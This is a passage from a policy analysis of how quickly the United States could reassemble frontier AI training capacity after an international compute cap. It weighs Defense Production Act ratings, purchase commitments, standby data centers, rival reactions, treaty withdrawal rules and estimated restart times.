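American AI companies would be buying alongside the government, and all of them would probably want to rebuild at the same time. If officials rated all their orders DO, no company would gain priority over another, just as none of the six vaccine companies did. They would move ahead only of foreign buyers and of customers who wanted the same parts for other products. If officials rated only one company's project, they would delay its American competitors, and if they chose badly, the country might get its first new frontier model later.

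Military orders would also compete with AI projects, since both need chips and power electronics. An AI project would need a DX rating to go ahead of a missile order rated DO, and with weapon stocks already low, the Cabinet might not grant one.

### Foreign suppliers

TSMC in Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and ASML in the Netherlands do not have to obey an American priority rating on what they make at home. Nvidia does have to obey one because it is an American company. If TSMC has already made chips for Nvidia's other customers, a rated order could require Nvidia to send them to the American project instead, without changing how many chips TSMC produces or ships.

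In 2020, the government used the Defense Production Act on 3M's respirator plants in China. Micron, which has factories in Asia, would be the obvious target for similar use of the Act to obtain memory. TSMC's factory in Arizona would also have to accept rated orders, although its chips may still need packaging in Taiwan.

Priority ratings give the United States considerable power over who receives existing chips but very little over how many get made. Nvidia would have to pass its rating on to its suppliers, but a Korean memory maker could ignore it and serve another customer first. Similarly, a rating on TSMC's Arizona plant could not force ASML to deliver a machine early from the Netherlands.

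Diverting chips could also provoke foreign governments, as the rating system did in 2021 when India and France accused the United States of blocking vaccine materials. This time, the governments affected could retaliate. If Nvidia canceled deliveries to Dutch or Korean buyers, their governments could tell ASML or SK Hynix to serve domestic customers before American ones. Getting one shipment a few weeks sooner could then delay the next by months.

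The Congressional Research Service notes that businesses in certain foreign countries count as domestic sources for support under Title III of the Act. The government could therefore pay those companies for priority that it has no power to require.

### The two-year limit after a long cap

As written, the two-year limit on rated orders concerns only goods that a company makes for its own use. Nvidia makes chips to sell, so a long cap would not give it a right to refuse. Bown reads the limit as covering all suppliers, who would have to accept rated orders only up to what they had sold in the past two years. Under that reading, a cap that stopped chip sales would steadily shrink what the government could demand. For a company that sold the same number each month until the cap began:

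quantity it must accept = monthly sales before the cap × (24 − months of cap)

A company that had sold 10,000 chips a month would have to accept an order for up to 120,000 after a one-year cap. After a cap of two years or more, it would not have to accept any order. The alternative limit, based on the share of production sold, would sometimes be higher, but it would also fall to zero after two years without a sale.

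The limit matters more for companies such as Google and Amazon, which design AI chips mainly for their own data centers. If they sold no chips to outsiders, they could refuse to sell any to the government, with or without a cap. Officials could instead order computing time, which both companies sell. A company that used its whole cluster for its own models could still object that it does not supply computing time.

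A cap could also lead a chip designer to end a product line. The designer could then refuse an order for those chips because it no longer supplied them, however the two-year rule was interpreted. Commerce could remove the two-year limit by changing its regulations, preferably before a cap ended, but that would not restore the production line.

### Redirecting computers already in use

Besides rating orders, the government may allocate materials, services and facilities. The 2020 vaccine contracts relied on ratings, so they do not show how allocation would work for computing.

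An allocation order can be a directive, a set-aside or an allotment. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders the government expects to place, and an allotment limits how much of a resource may go to a particular use. The wording of the Defense Production Act seems to cover both a cloud company's computing time, as a service, and its data center, as a facility.

If a cap had limited training but left data centers running, allocation could be the fastest tool in the Act, because the chips and electricity would already be in place. Setting aside one-tenth of a campus like Abilene would provide roughly the computing power of 100,000 H100s. At peak speed, that would pass 10^27 operations in just under four months. The reserved chips would have to be in one well-connected cluster, because a training run could not make good use of small amounts of spare capacity scattered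 across the country.

The government might not need to order this, because an AI company with its own data centers would probably want to resume training as soon as the cap ended. Allocation would matter if the owner preferred to keep serving paying customers, or if the government wanted one national project to have more computing power than any single company could provide.

An order to one cloud company would be easier to defend than an order to the whole industry. If officials told every large provider to reserve a tenth of its capacity, the providers could argue that the government was controlling general distribution in the civilian market. The government would then have to show that computing was scarce and that it could not meet defense needs in a less disruptive way. Officials might reply that this test applies to a "material" and that cloud computing is a service. That reply would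 be weaker if the order named chips, which are plainly materials.

Owners could also argue that the government was taking their property. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. At the time, the Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Officials who reserved computing time at the usual price could say they were only choosing the customer. That argument would be hard to maintain if they took over a company's private cluster and installed their own staff.

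Even a lawful order could lead to claims for compensation. A hospital or bank that lost its cloud service could not recover damages from a provider that had obeyed the order, so it might sue the government. A company forced to remove a model's safeguards could also bring a free-speech claim, a risk that an order for computing time alone would mostly avoid.

Even if the government won most of these cases, the delay could cancel out the time it had hoped to save. Buying chips takes about half a year if the supplier already has the memory. If a judge blocked an allocation order for six months, a project that had bought its chips on the first day would have them just as soon as one relying on the order.

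## Purchase commitments and early construction applied to AI

Priority ratings mostly decide who gets existing output, so the vaccine program also spent money to increase production. Several writers have proposed something similar for AI, though not all of their proposals include the program's purchase commitments or early construction.

### What the proposals borrow

In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposes a program to build an AI system that does ten years' worth of machine-learning research in one year. The government would define the goal and the tests for it, coordinate computing power, protect the private labs from spies and fund a few ambitious research projects.

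Laye prefers this to a new Manhattan Project, in which the government would run the research itself, because the leading researchers now work for a few private companies. Laye's proposal includes the vaccine program's coordination but none of its three industrial mechanisms. Laye is nevertheless "certain" that the proposed program would succeed within a year. The vaccine record doesn't support that confidence, because much of the speed of vaccine development in 2020 came from earlier research.

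The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a much more detailed plan in 2025. In "special compute zones", the government would help companies quickly build training clusters of at least 5 gigawatts (GW), nearly five times the total power of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus. Priority ratings would speed up deliveries of gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. Loans and purchase agreements under Title III of the Defense Production Act would help finance power plants, and exceptions in environmental law would shorten permitting. In return, companies would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. IFP thinks companies now spend too little on security because each fears falling behind its competitors.

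IFP cites Operation Warp Speed only as evidence that the government can move quickly. It credits the program with producing the first COVID-19 vaccine in nine months, compared with an average of ten years for a new drug. This overstates the program's role, since Pfizer developed that vaccine without federal money.

Other proposals come closer to the vaccine contracts. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), a university policy group, argued that the government could use the Defense Production Act to buy AI chips ahead of other customers, pay for them from the Act's own fund and create a public cloud. CSIS wants the Commerce Department to encourage large cloud companies to commit voluntarily to buying American-made chips. It also wants the Energy Department to support at least 10 GW of nuclear projects by 2030. The department would agree to buy the projects' power, then resell it to private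 firms as the plants near completion.

| Proposal | Tools it shares with the vaccine program | What they would apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | Central coordination and shared goals | AI research |
| IFP | Priority ratings, loans and purchase agreements | Power equipment and power plants |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | Priority ratings and federal purchases | AI chips for a public cloud |
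| CSIS | Purchase commitments | American-made chips and nuclear power |

The last three respond to a shortage of chips or power. A long compute cap could create the opposite problem, a shortage of customers.

### What federal money would add now

The first vaccine awards totaled $12.8 billion. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic alone disclosed $895.4 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). An amended filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

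That is 70 times the vaccine awards. However, some of Anthropic's payments run to 2045, and officials wanted vaccine doses within months. A fairer comparison is the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, which is about five and a half times the vaccine awards.

The federal government is also spending heavily on AI. In May 2026 the White House approved $9 billion for AI chips for the spy agencies, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reported another $5 billion for an Energy Department program. The $14 billion total exceeds the vaccine awards but is only a fifth of what one AI company owes in a year.

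Private contracts already do much of what the vaccine contracts did. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story from September, describes agreements with six suppliers. About 80 percent of the $518 billion is in commitments that Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay for regardless of how much computing it uses.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Anthropic's way out |
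|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Not reported | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar to Google |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Mostly 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |

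Private firms also share the risk of buying equipment early. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The entity has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's commitments cover facilities that have not opened yet. But $213.8 billion of the total is less firm, because it comes with termination rights or depends on suppliers obtaining funding, sites and regulatory approval.

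More federal money for chips would mostly raise their price or take them from other buyers, because memory and packaging limit how many servers anyone can make. CSIS argues that data-center and power companies have no trouble attracting private capital, so federal money should cover risks that private investors neglect. One is losing access to chips from Taiwan. Another is that nuclear plants and transmission lines are very long-lived investments, and few investors want to wait that long for a return.

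IFP finds a similar gap in gas power. AI chips last about four years, but a gas turbine takes closer to 20 years to pay for itself. Each time a data center's owner replaces the chips, the owner can move to a site with cheaper power, leaving the old plant without its main customer. The government could cover part of the risk of losing that customer in later years, while companies pay for the chips.

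Federal policy has moved partly in this direction. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the federal government offers faster permits and federal land, and the large technology companies pay for power and grid upgrades. No private buyer can supply those permits or that land. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* lists a $1.9 billion program to increase the capacity of transmission lines.

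### How a lasting cap would change demand

A strict cap on training would affect the largest part of Anthropic's computing budget. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and $2.4 billion to serve customers. Development took about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic could use some of the freed chips to serve customers, but only if demand rose enough to use them.

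Meanwhile, Anthropic would still owe most of the money, unless its contracts excused payment after a change in the law. Its customers have committed far less to it. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, or 2 percent of the $475 billion or more it had committed to cloud computing. Many customers can leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's total commitments fall before the end of 2030, and that the company says it needs significant revenue growth to meet them.

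A cap would also hurt cloud companies. Blodget (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that CoreWeave and similar firms borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand for AI computing would keep growing extremely fast for years. A cap could bankrupt some of them, which would make lenders more reluctant to finance new computing capacity after the cap ended.

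A company thinking of rebuilding would then have to consider the risk of another cap. This is a new form of the hold-up problem, in which the government could make a finished data center nearly worthless by signing another treaty.

A purchase commitment could cover that risk. Let C be the cost of a campus and r the chance that a new cap arrives before the campus earns anything. If the government promises to repay a share g of the cost in that case, the company breaks even when

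earnings needed if no cap returns = C × (1 − r × g) ÷ (1 − r)

If r is one in three, a campus that cost $31.2 billion, like Stargate Abilene, would have to earn $46.8 billion without a federal promise. If the government promised to cover 85 percent of the cost should the cap return, the share that Ahuja and colleagues recommended for vaccine plants, the campus would have to earn $33.5 billion. The government would pay $26.5 billion if the cap returned and nothing otherwise, for an expected cost of $8.8 billion.

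However, each guarantee would make a new treaty more expensive to sign. With ten such campuses, the United States would owe $265 billion as soon as it accepted another cap. Anyone who hoped to restore the agreement would have good reason to oppose the guarantees or insist on a low limit.

Companies may also rebuild without purchase commitments. Anthropic took on $900 billion in obligations without knowing how much its customers would buy, and the prospect of training the first new frontier model would tempt every AI company. Much would depend on how the cap ended. If a rival had openly cheated, few investors would expect another cap soon, but if the agreement had merely expired during negotiations, investors would have more reason to wait.

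Purchase commitments would probably do more for suppliers of turbines, transformers and memory, which aren't racing to build a new model and could be left with unused factories. IFP describes the stalemate this risk creates in nuclear power, where suppliers won't expand without firm orders and customers won't order until they trust the supply. A federal order could break this stalemate.

### A contract for capacity

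An AI contract for a fixed amount of computing would have the same weakness as the vaccine contracts, because it would pay for output rather than capacity. A supplier could fill an order for 10^27 operations with 100,000 H100 chips in just under four months, or with 10,000 in a little over three years. The government should instead buy a cluster of a stated size, ready by a stated date.

Private companies already sign contracts for capacity. Cape Fear Advisors cites a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts (MW) at a Kentucky campus, to be delivered in 2027 and 2028. An article in C3 News Mag suggests payments at five milestones for power plants on Energy Department land. The milestones range from a first 5 MW within six months to several gigawatts in five to ten years.

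A contract for reassembly could combine milestones like these with a separate exit at each stage.

| Milestone | Test before payment | If the government stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The company controls the land and has its permits | The company keeps the site |
| Power | The connection or power plant carries the full planned load | The company may supply another user |
| Building and cooling | Heaters in place of chips run at full power | The company may rent out the building |
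| Chips | The supplier installs and connects every rack | The government keeps or resells the chips |
| Working cluster | Staff keep a training run going for 30 days | The government resells its computing time |

The first three stages could happen during a cap, if the treaty allowed it, while the last two would wait for the cap to end. The 30-day run is there because Emergent's vaccine plant had buildings and equipment but could not reliably make a usable product. A bonus for finishing the last stage early would reward something the company controls.

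Some exit terms in private contracts would work badly for a government. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, and either side may leave on 90 days' notice. Leaving would therefore cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion. A supplier with the same right could abandon a government contract in a crisis, when other buyers would pay more. Only the government should have the right to leave early, and it would have to pay the supplier for that advantage.

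Google's terms are a better model for the years when the government needs little computing. The government would pay for any shortfall, then reduce its loss by reselling the computing time to private companies, much as CSIS proposes for nuclear power.

The government should also settle the price in advance. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic, computing costs significantly more under short-term commitments than under its multi-year deals. If the government waited until the cap had ended, it would be bidding for short-term computing against every AI company in the country. An option at a fixed price, like those in Moderna's contract, would protect it from paying more.

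### Building before a cap ends

Vaccine companies built plants during the trials because they expected results within months. The AI counterpart would be to prepare sites, power and chip orders while a cap was still in force. The uncertainty would be political, since nobody would know when, or whether, they could use the equipment for frontier training. Scher and colleagues say their proposed halt could last decades.

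The length of the wait affects some parts much more than others. Suppose a cap has a 10 percent chance of ending in any given year. Then

chance that it ends within n years = 1 − 0.9^n

The chance that the cap ends is 34 percent within four years, about the useful life of AI chips, and 88 percent within 20 years, the time a gas turbine takes to pay for itself. Someone who bought both on the first day would probably use the turbine but never use the chips for frontier training. If the cap had a fixed expiry date, planners could time each order so that the part arrived by then, ordering power equipment first and chips last.

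Another, more serious difference from 2020 is that other countries would react to a data center built early, which could affect whether the cap survives. Building a vaccine plant early had no effect on whether the vaccine worked.

### What a standby site would cost

A standby site is one that its owner keeps ready but does not use for frontier training. An owner who switches the chips off earns no revenue from them but still bears nearly the same yearly cost as the owner of a busy cluster. IFP puts the capital cost of an H100 data center at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity costs roughly $560 per chip a year, about 5 percent of the yearly capital cost.

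Keeping a campus without chips is far cheaper than keeping a complete one up to date. Suppose two-thirds of Abilene's $31.2 billion went to chips and related equipment that last four years, and the rest to land, power and buildings that last 15. The chips and related equipment would lose about $5.2 billion in value each year, and everything else about $0.7 billion. Over a ten-year cap, the complete campus would cost about $59 billion and the one without chips about $7 billion, excluding interest, repairs and guards. The gap would be smaller if the cap also slowed the development of better chips.

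Staff are harder to keep ready. Like the reserve vaccine plants, a standby site would give them little regular work, and a strict cap on the size of training runs would also limit practice. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need only about 28 hours at peak speed to reach the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, so its operators could never practice keeping a large run going for weeks.

An ordinary commercial data center could therefore make a better reserve than an idle one. It would earn money by serving existing models, replace its chips as they aged and give its operators daily practice with large numbers of processors, though not with frontier training. Scher and colleagues would allow this use in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, giving them a good chance of noticing if the owner switched to a forbidden training run.

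An empty standby building would not by itself break the agreement's limit on unmonitored hardware, because that limit counts chips. Filling the building would be harder, because governments in the agreement would track new chips as factories made them and would probably notice a large advance order. They would also watch electricity use and carry out challenge inspections. Negotiators worried about a quick breakout could also limit empty data centers.

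### How a rival would read the preparations

China could find a standby site without inspectors. Chinese officials could see from satellite images like those Epoch AI uses that an empty building had enough cooling for 100,000 chips, but they could not tell whether its owner intended to wait for the cap to end.

China might respond to American preparation by preparing sites of its own. If China needed 12 months to catch up and the United States needed three months to restart, the response window in Gan's model would be nine months. If American preparation cut the restart to one month, the window would widen to 11. If China's preparation then cut its catch-up time by two months, the window would return to nine, and both countries would have paid for sites they hoped not to use.

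The result could be worse if China cut its catch-up time by five months. The window would then shrink to six months, below the 6.89 months at which the agreement fails in Gan's main example. China might well gain more from such a contest, since it dominates the production of transformers and switchgear.

Some preparations would cause less alarm than others for the time they saved.

| Preparation | Wait it could avoid | Cost of keeping it ready | How a rival might see it |
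|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and transformers | 2–3 years for transformers, up to 5–10 for a connection | Low per year, because the equipment lasts for decades | Ordinary industry could use them |
| Empty building with liquid cooling | About 16 months on open land | Moderate | Hard to explain except as a future AI site |
| Chips in storage or on order | Half a year to more than a year | High, because chips lose value quickly | Close to cheating |
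| Experienced training staff | Unknown | Salaries, plus permitted work to keep them in practice | Ambiguous, since they could also work on a secret project |

A grid connection is the best place to start because it takes the longest to get. A factory could use the power until the cap ended, if its owner agreed to give it up at short notice. Buying chips early would save the least time per dollar and worry a rival most.

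Openness would reduce the alarm but not remove it. The two countries could declare their standby sites, agree on equal total capacity and let inspectors confirm that the buildings held no chips. If they also wanted to store chips, they could put them under seals that both sides checked, so that breaking a seal would give the other country some warning. IFP's bargain of federal help in return for better security could then also require companies to give the treaty's inspectors access to any site kept ready with federal money. Secret preparation would avoid provoking China only until someone discovered it, and it would then look much more like cheating than a declared site would.

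## How long reassembly would take from different starting points

A standby site could save the United States years or no time, depending on what else the cap had left in place. The country might still have its AI chips running in data centers, have them in storage, have no chips, or have lost both the chips and the fabs that make them. Across those four starting points, the wait for a new frontier model ranges from about three months to more than six years.

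### The calculation

Companies can order chips, put up buildings and arrange power at the same time, so the slowest of the three sets the pace. Chips typically arrive at the end of construction, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*. Staff then install and connect the racks, and training comes last:

time to a new model = longest of (chips, site, power) + integration + training

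The target here is a campus the size of Stargate Abilene, with the computing power of about a million H100 chips. Running for three months at 30 percent of peak speed, it would perform about 2.4 × 10^27 operations. This is a modest target, since Epoch AI expected in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since mid-2024. If countries outside a cap kept up that pace for two years, the leading site would have about eleven times as much computing power, and a rebuilt Abilene would no longer be at the frontier.

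The inputs vary in quality. Observed figures come from finished work. Estimated figures come from analysts or from lead times reported in 2026. Assumed figures are round numbers that a planner should replace with better ones.

| Step | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve and test stored chips | 1–3 | Assumed |
| Buy new chips from running fabs | 12–24 | Estimated, from the wait for memory |
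| Build a fab, then make a first large batch of chips | 54–66 | Estimated (48–60 for the fab) and assumed (6 for the batch) |
| Build a campus on open land | 25 | Estimated: Abilene's 29 months, less 4 for racks |
| Bring power to a new campus | 26–38 | Estimated |
| Restart a cluster already in place | 0–2 | Assumed |
| Install and connect racks | 4 | Observed at Abilene's first building |
| Train a model | 3–6 | Assumed |

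The power estimate starts from 20 American projects in Epoch AI's database. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that sites with their own power took an average of 13 months to start operating, and sites on the grid took 25. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because grid queues have grown and the database may overrepresent unusually fast projects. They also allow a year for the rest of a site to come online. Adding that year and subtracting four months for racks gives 26 to 38 months. Their model site is only 100 megawatts (MW), and they exclude early planning and permits, so a large campus at the back of a grid queue could take much longer.

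The training estimate includes three months for the final run and up to three more for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use large amounts of computing to test ideas and generate data before the final run. A team returning after a long cap would have more to test than usual. Companies could make the final run longer, but Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile.

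### Four starting points

Two of the four starting points depend heavily on whether the campus has kept its buildings and power, so the table splits them.

| Starting point | What sets the pace | Months to restore capacity | Months to a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed and powered | Training | 0–2 | 3–8 |
| Chips stored, campus kept | Installing racks | 1–3 + 4 = 5–7 | 8–13 |
| Chips stored, campus lost | Power | 26–38 + 4 = 30–42 | 33–48 |
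| Chips gone, campus kept | Chips and memory | 12–24 + 4 = 16–28 | 19–34 |
| Chips gone, campus lost | Power | 26–38 + 4 = 30–42 | 33–48 |
| Fabs gone | A new fab | 54–66 + 4 = 58–70 | 61–76 |

**The chips are installed and powered.** A cap on training alone would leave the country in this position if companies could keep serving existing models. Operators would know which chips worked because they used them every day, but they would need time to move customers elsewhere and test the network for one very large job. The two-month upper limit also allows for some failures if the chips had been switched off, but most of the wait is the training itself.

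If the chips had been stored or dispersed and an empty campus were ready, crews could restore capacity in five to seven months, assuming they could fill all eight of Abilene's buildings at once. Filling only four at a time would add four months.

Dispersed chips would take longer to collect than chips in one warehouse, but the country would need only a small share of them. The world had the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s at the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, and a data center the size of Abilene needs about 5 percent of that.

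If the campus had given up its power connection, paying to store the chips would save no time. Reassembly would still take 33 to 48 months, the same as for a country that had to buy every chip new, because the new chips would arrive before the power did.

**If the chips are gone but the fabs are running**, memory is the most likely cause of delay. Losing the campus as well would add 14 months, because crews could do much of the building while they waited for chips. If the chips were in storage, losing the campus would add 25 to 35 months.

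The estimate of one to two years for new chips depends on how many AI chips the fabs had been making. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a cap covered only some countries and sales elsewhere kept growing at that rate, quarterly output would be about six times as large after two years, and one campus would take a much smaller share of it. If nobody had made AI chips for several years, chip designers and packaging plants would also have to restart their work, and two years might not be enough.

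**If the fabs were gone**, building a new one would take long enough for crews to build the campus and connect its power in the meantime. The table's estimate of five to six years assumes that companies such as ASML still exist and will sell their machines. If the world had decommissioned both its AI chips and the chip supply chain, Scher and colleagues think a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure.

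### What the three mechanisms would save

The next table shows how many months each of the vaccine program's three mechanisms might save if the government used it alone. The last column combines all three.

| Starting point | Priority ratings | Purchase commitments | Early construction | Months to a new model with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed and powered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3–8 |
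| Chips stored, campus kept | Up to 1, on spare parts | 0 | 0 | 8–12 |
| Chips stored, campus lost | 1–13, on power | 0 | 25–35, on site and power | 8–12 |
| Chips gone, campus kept | Up to 6, on chips | Up to 6, on chips | 0 | 13–28 |
| Chips gone, campus lost | 1–13, on power | 0 | 14, on site and power | 13–28 |
| Fabs gone | 0 | 42, if they keep a fab open | 24, if a fab starts two years early | 13–28 |

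The savings within a row cannot be added together, because removing one delay can leave another still holding up the work. If both the chips and the campus are gone, a priority rating on chips saves no time while the site is still waiting for power, though it could save six months once the campus is ready.

Those six months are an assumption, based on the difference between a year's wait for chips today and the half-year that Epoch AI estimated in 2025, before memory became so scarce. The table also assumes that foreign suppliers cooperate and that the government rates only one project.

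A rating on power equipment could save at most 13 months, because the buildings would still take 25 months. Even that saving would depend on the utility finishing its own work in time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that using the Defense Production Act to choose which customers get scarce parts could misfire in a fast-moving industry. They would rather shorten permitting and grid queues, which would speed up the same step without taking equipment from other customers.

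Purchase commitments save no time in most rows of the table because data-center companies already have strong reasons to hurry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Commitments would matter more if companies held back for fear of another cap, but the table doesn't include that delay. They could save the most time, 42 months, if the government made them years earlier, during the cap, and bought enough ordinary chips to keep a fab open, because the country would then start with running fabs.

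Early construction saves the most time when power is the bottleneck, but only if work starts 26 to 38 months before the cap ends. If the cap collapsed without warning before anyone had started building, there would be no time savings.

### Where the vaccine program's speed is a fair guide

Moderna took 230 days, or about seven and a half months, to get from its production contract to its 100 millionth dose, and it started with a finished design and access to existing plants. A country with stored chips and an empty, powered campus would start from a similar position and wait an estimated 8 to 13 months for a model, which is not far from Moderna's time.

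A country without chips would wait two and a half to four and a half times as long as those 230 days if the fabs were running, and eight to ten times as long if they were gone. The vaccine program depended on suppliers that could already make vials, filters and bioreactors, though not enough of them. Vaccine production took longer to start where companies first had to convert a plant, as Merck did, or build one, as BioNTech did in Singapore.

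For a country with installed chips, the vaccine record could instead make reassembly look slower than it would be. Officials who took seven months as the fastest possible mobilization might assume they had that long to respond to a cheating rival, but the rival could finish a model in three months.

### What withdrawal rules assume about chips

The most detailed proposals for ending a cap set very different notice periods. Finke recommends letting a member leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and proof that the departing country will be unable to train dangerous AI.

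Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data center. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so if a member gave notice on the day construction began, it would be free to train at about the time the outsider finished.

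The rule therefore assumes that both the outsider and the member already have their chips. A member with installed chips could start training as soon as the notice ended. If its chips were gone, it would be legally free to train after four months but would need another 12 to 24 months to restore capacity, even with a campus ready and an order placed on the first day. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an increase in the outsider's computing power. If they could track chips well enough to anticipate the purchase, they could give notice earlier.

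Four months is a fairly short withdrawal notice period for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. The New START nuclear treaty required three months' notice, its predecessor START six months, the Paris climate agreement a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

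Scher and colleagues assume almost the opposite about a country that leaves the agreement. During its 12 months' notice, the country must send its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines to places that the governing council controls, or permanently disable them. It would leave without its fabs and be at least five years away from a new frontier model.

But while a country remains a member, the same draft lets its large data centers stay where they are, privately owned and under inspection. A government that wanted to resume training would have little reason to give notice, because it would wait more than five years for a new model if it obeyed the withdrawal rules, but might need only three to eight months if it expelled the inspectors and kept its chips.

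Scher and colleagues recognize this weakness, noting that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions to get its weapons. Their draft relies on the threat of sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centers. They also suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or keeping important hardware in third countries. Either would deprive a country of its installed chips and raise its wait from months to years. They chose to let chips stay in use so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI.

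For a member that stays in the agreement, the important comparison is between its own wait and the departing country's. If it starts preparing on the day of the notice, it keeps pace when

notice period + leaver's time to a model ≥ own time to a model

If both countries have installed chips, they can keep pace with each other without a notice period. If the country that leaves has installed chips and needs three months to reassemble, while the other has none and needs 19, the notice period would have to last 16 months. Negotiators should therefore match the two countries' chip stocks before they argue about the length of the notice period.

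### How many chips a cap would have to remove

Destroying most of the chips might not change breakout time much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. If that share held in March 2026, the country had the equivalent of about 15 million H100s. A cap would have had to remove more than 93 percent of them to leave too few for one three-month, Abilene-sized run. A nine-month run would need only a third as many chips, so the cap would have had to remove almost 98 percent to prevent it.

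Gan's economic model of a pause supports the same conclusion. In the model, quadrupling a country's research computing power only doubles its pace of research, so destroying three-quarters of its chips would halve that pace. Catch-up time also depends on the follower's computing power relative to the leader's. In Gan's example, a follower with as much as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, compared with 12 months for the weaker follower, and deterring the stronger follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

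An agreement could be unworkable if only one country had to store its chips. A country with stored chips and a ready campus needs five to seven months to restart, and the agreement in Gan's main example would fail if restarting took more than about five months. If the rival also had to store its chips, it would take longer to catch up too, and the agreement could work.

### Testing the estimates

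**Faster construction.** If AI and robots halved the time needed for buildings and power, a country with stored chips and no campus would wait 20 to 29 months for a model, down from 33 to 48. A country with an intact campus but no chips would save no time. Halving the time for a new fab as well would cut the longest wait to between 37 and 46 months. Epoch AI thinks robots could speed up construction and AI could improve project designs, but calls these possibilities very speculative.

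Companies may achieve much of this without robots. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX plans to build about 13 gigawatts of data centers in 2027. They found 3.6 gigawatts under construction in November 2026, had identified more than 9 gigawatts in total, and think the plan is possible. If SpaceX comes close, 25 months will seem a slow time for building a campus.

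**More efficient training.** Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once needed an Abilene-sized campus would need about 38,000 H100s and roughly 30 MW. Companies have bought tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, and many existing buildings could supply that much power. If the site were ready within the same six months, a country that had lost its chips and its campus could have the model in 13 to 16 months.

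Over the five years it takes to build a fab, the same trend would reduce the requirement 243-fold, to about 4,200 H100s. A country that had overlooked a few thousand chips in storage might recover its old capability sooner than one waiting for a new fab. But a rival that had kept a million chips could use the same methods to train a far better model.

The ban on AI research that Scher and colleagues also propose would slow this trend. But progress is not always steady. They cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut computing needs about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

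Political delay adds to the total from every starting point because it comes before all the other steps. Six months of debate would triple the shortest wait for a country with installed chips, from three months to nine, but would add at most a tenth to the wait for a new fab. The fastest construction methods may also cause the most argument. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines power the Memphis expansion and have led to fights over permits and pollution. A rival that secretly broke the cap would have settled such arguments before it started, so the delay would fall on the responding country.
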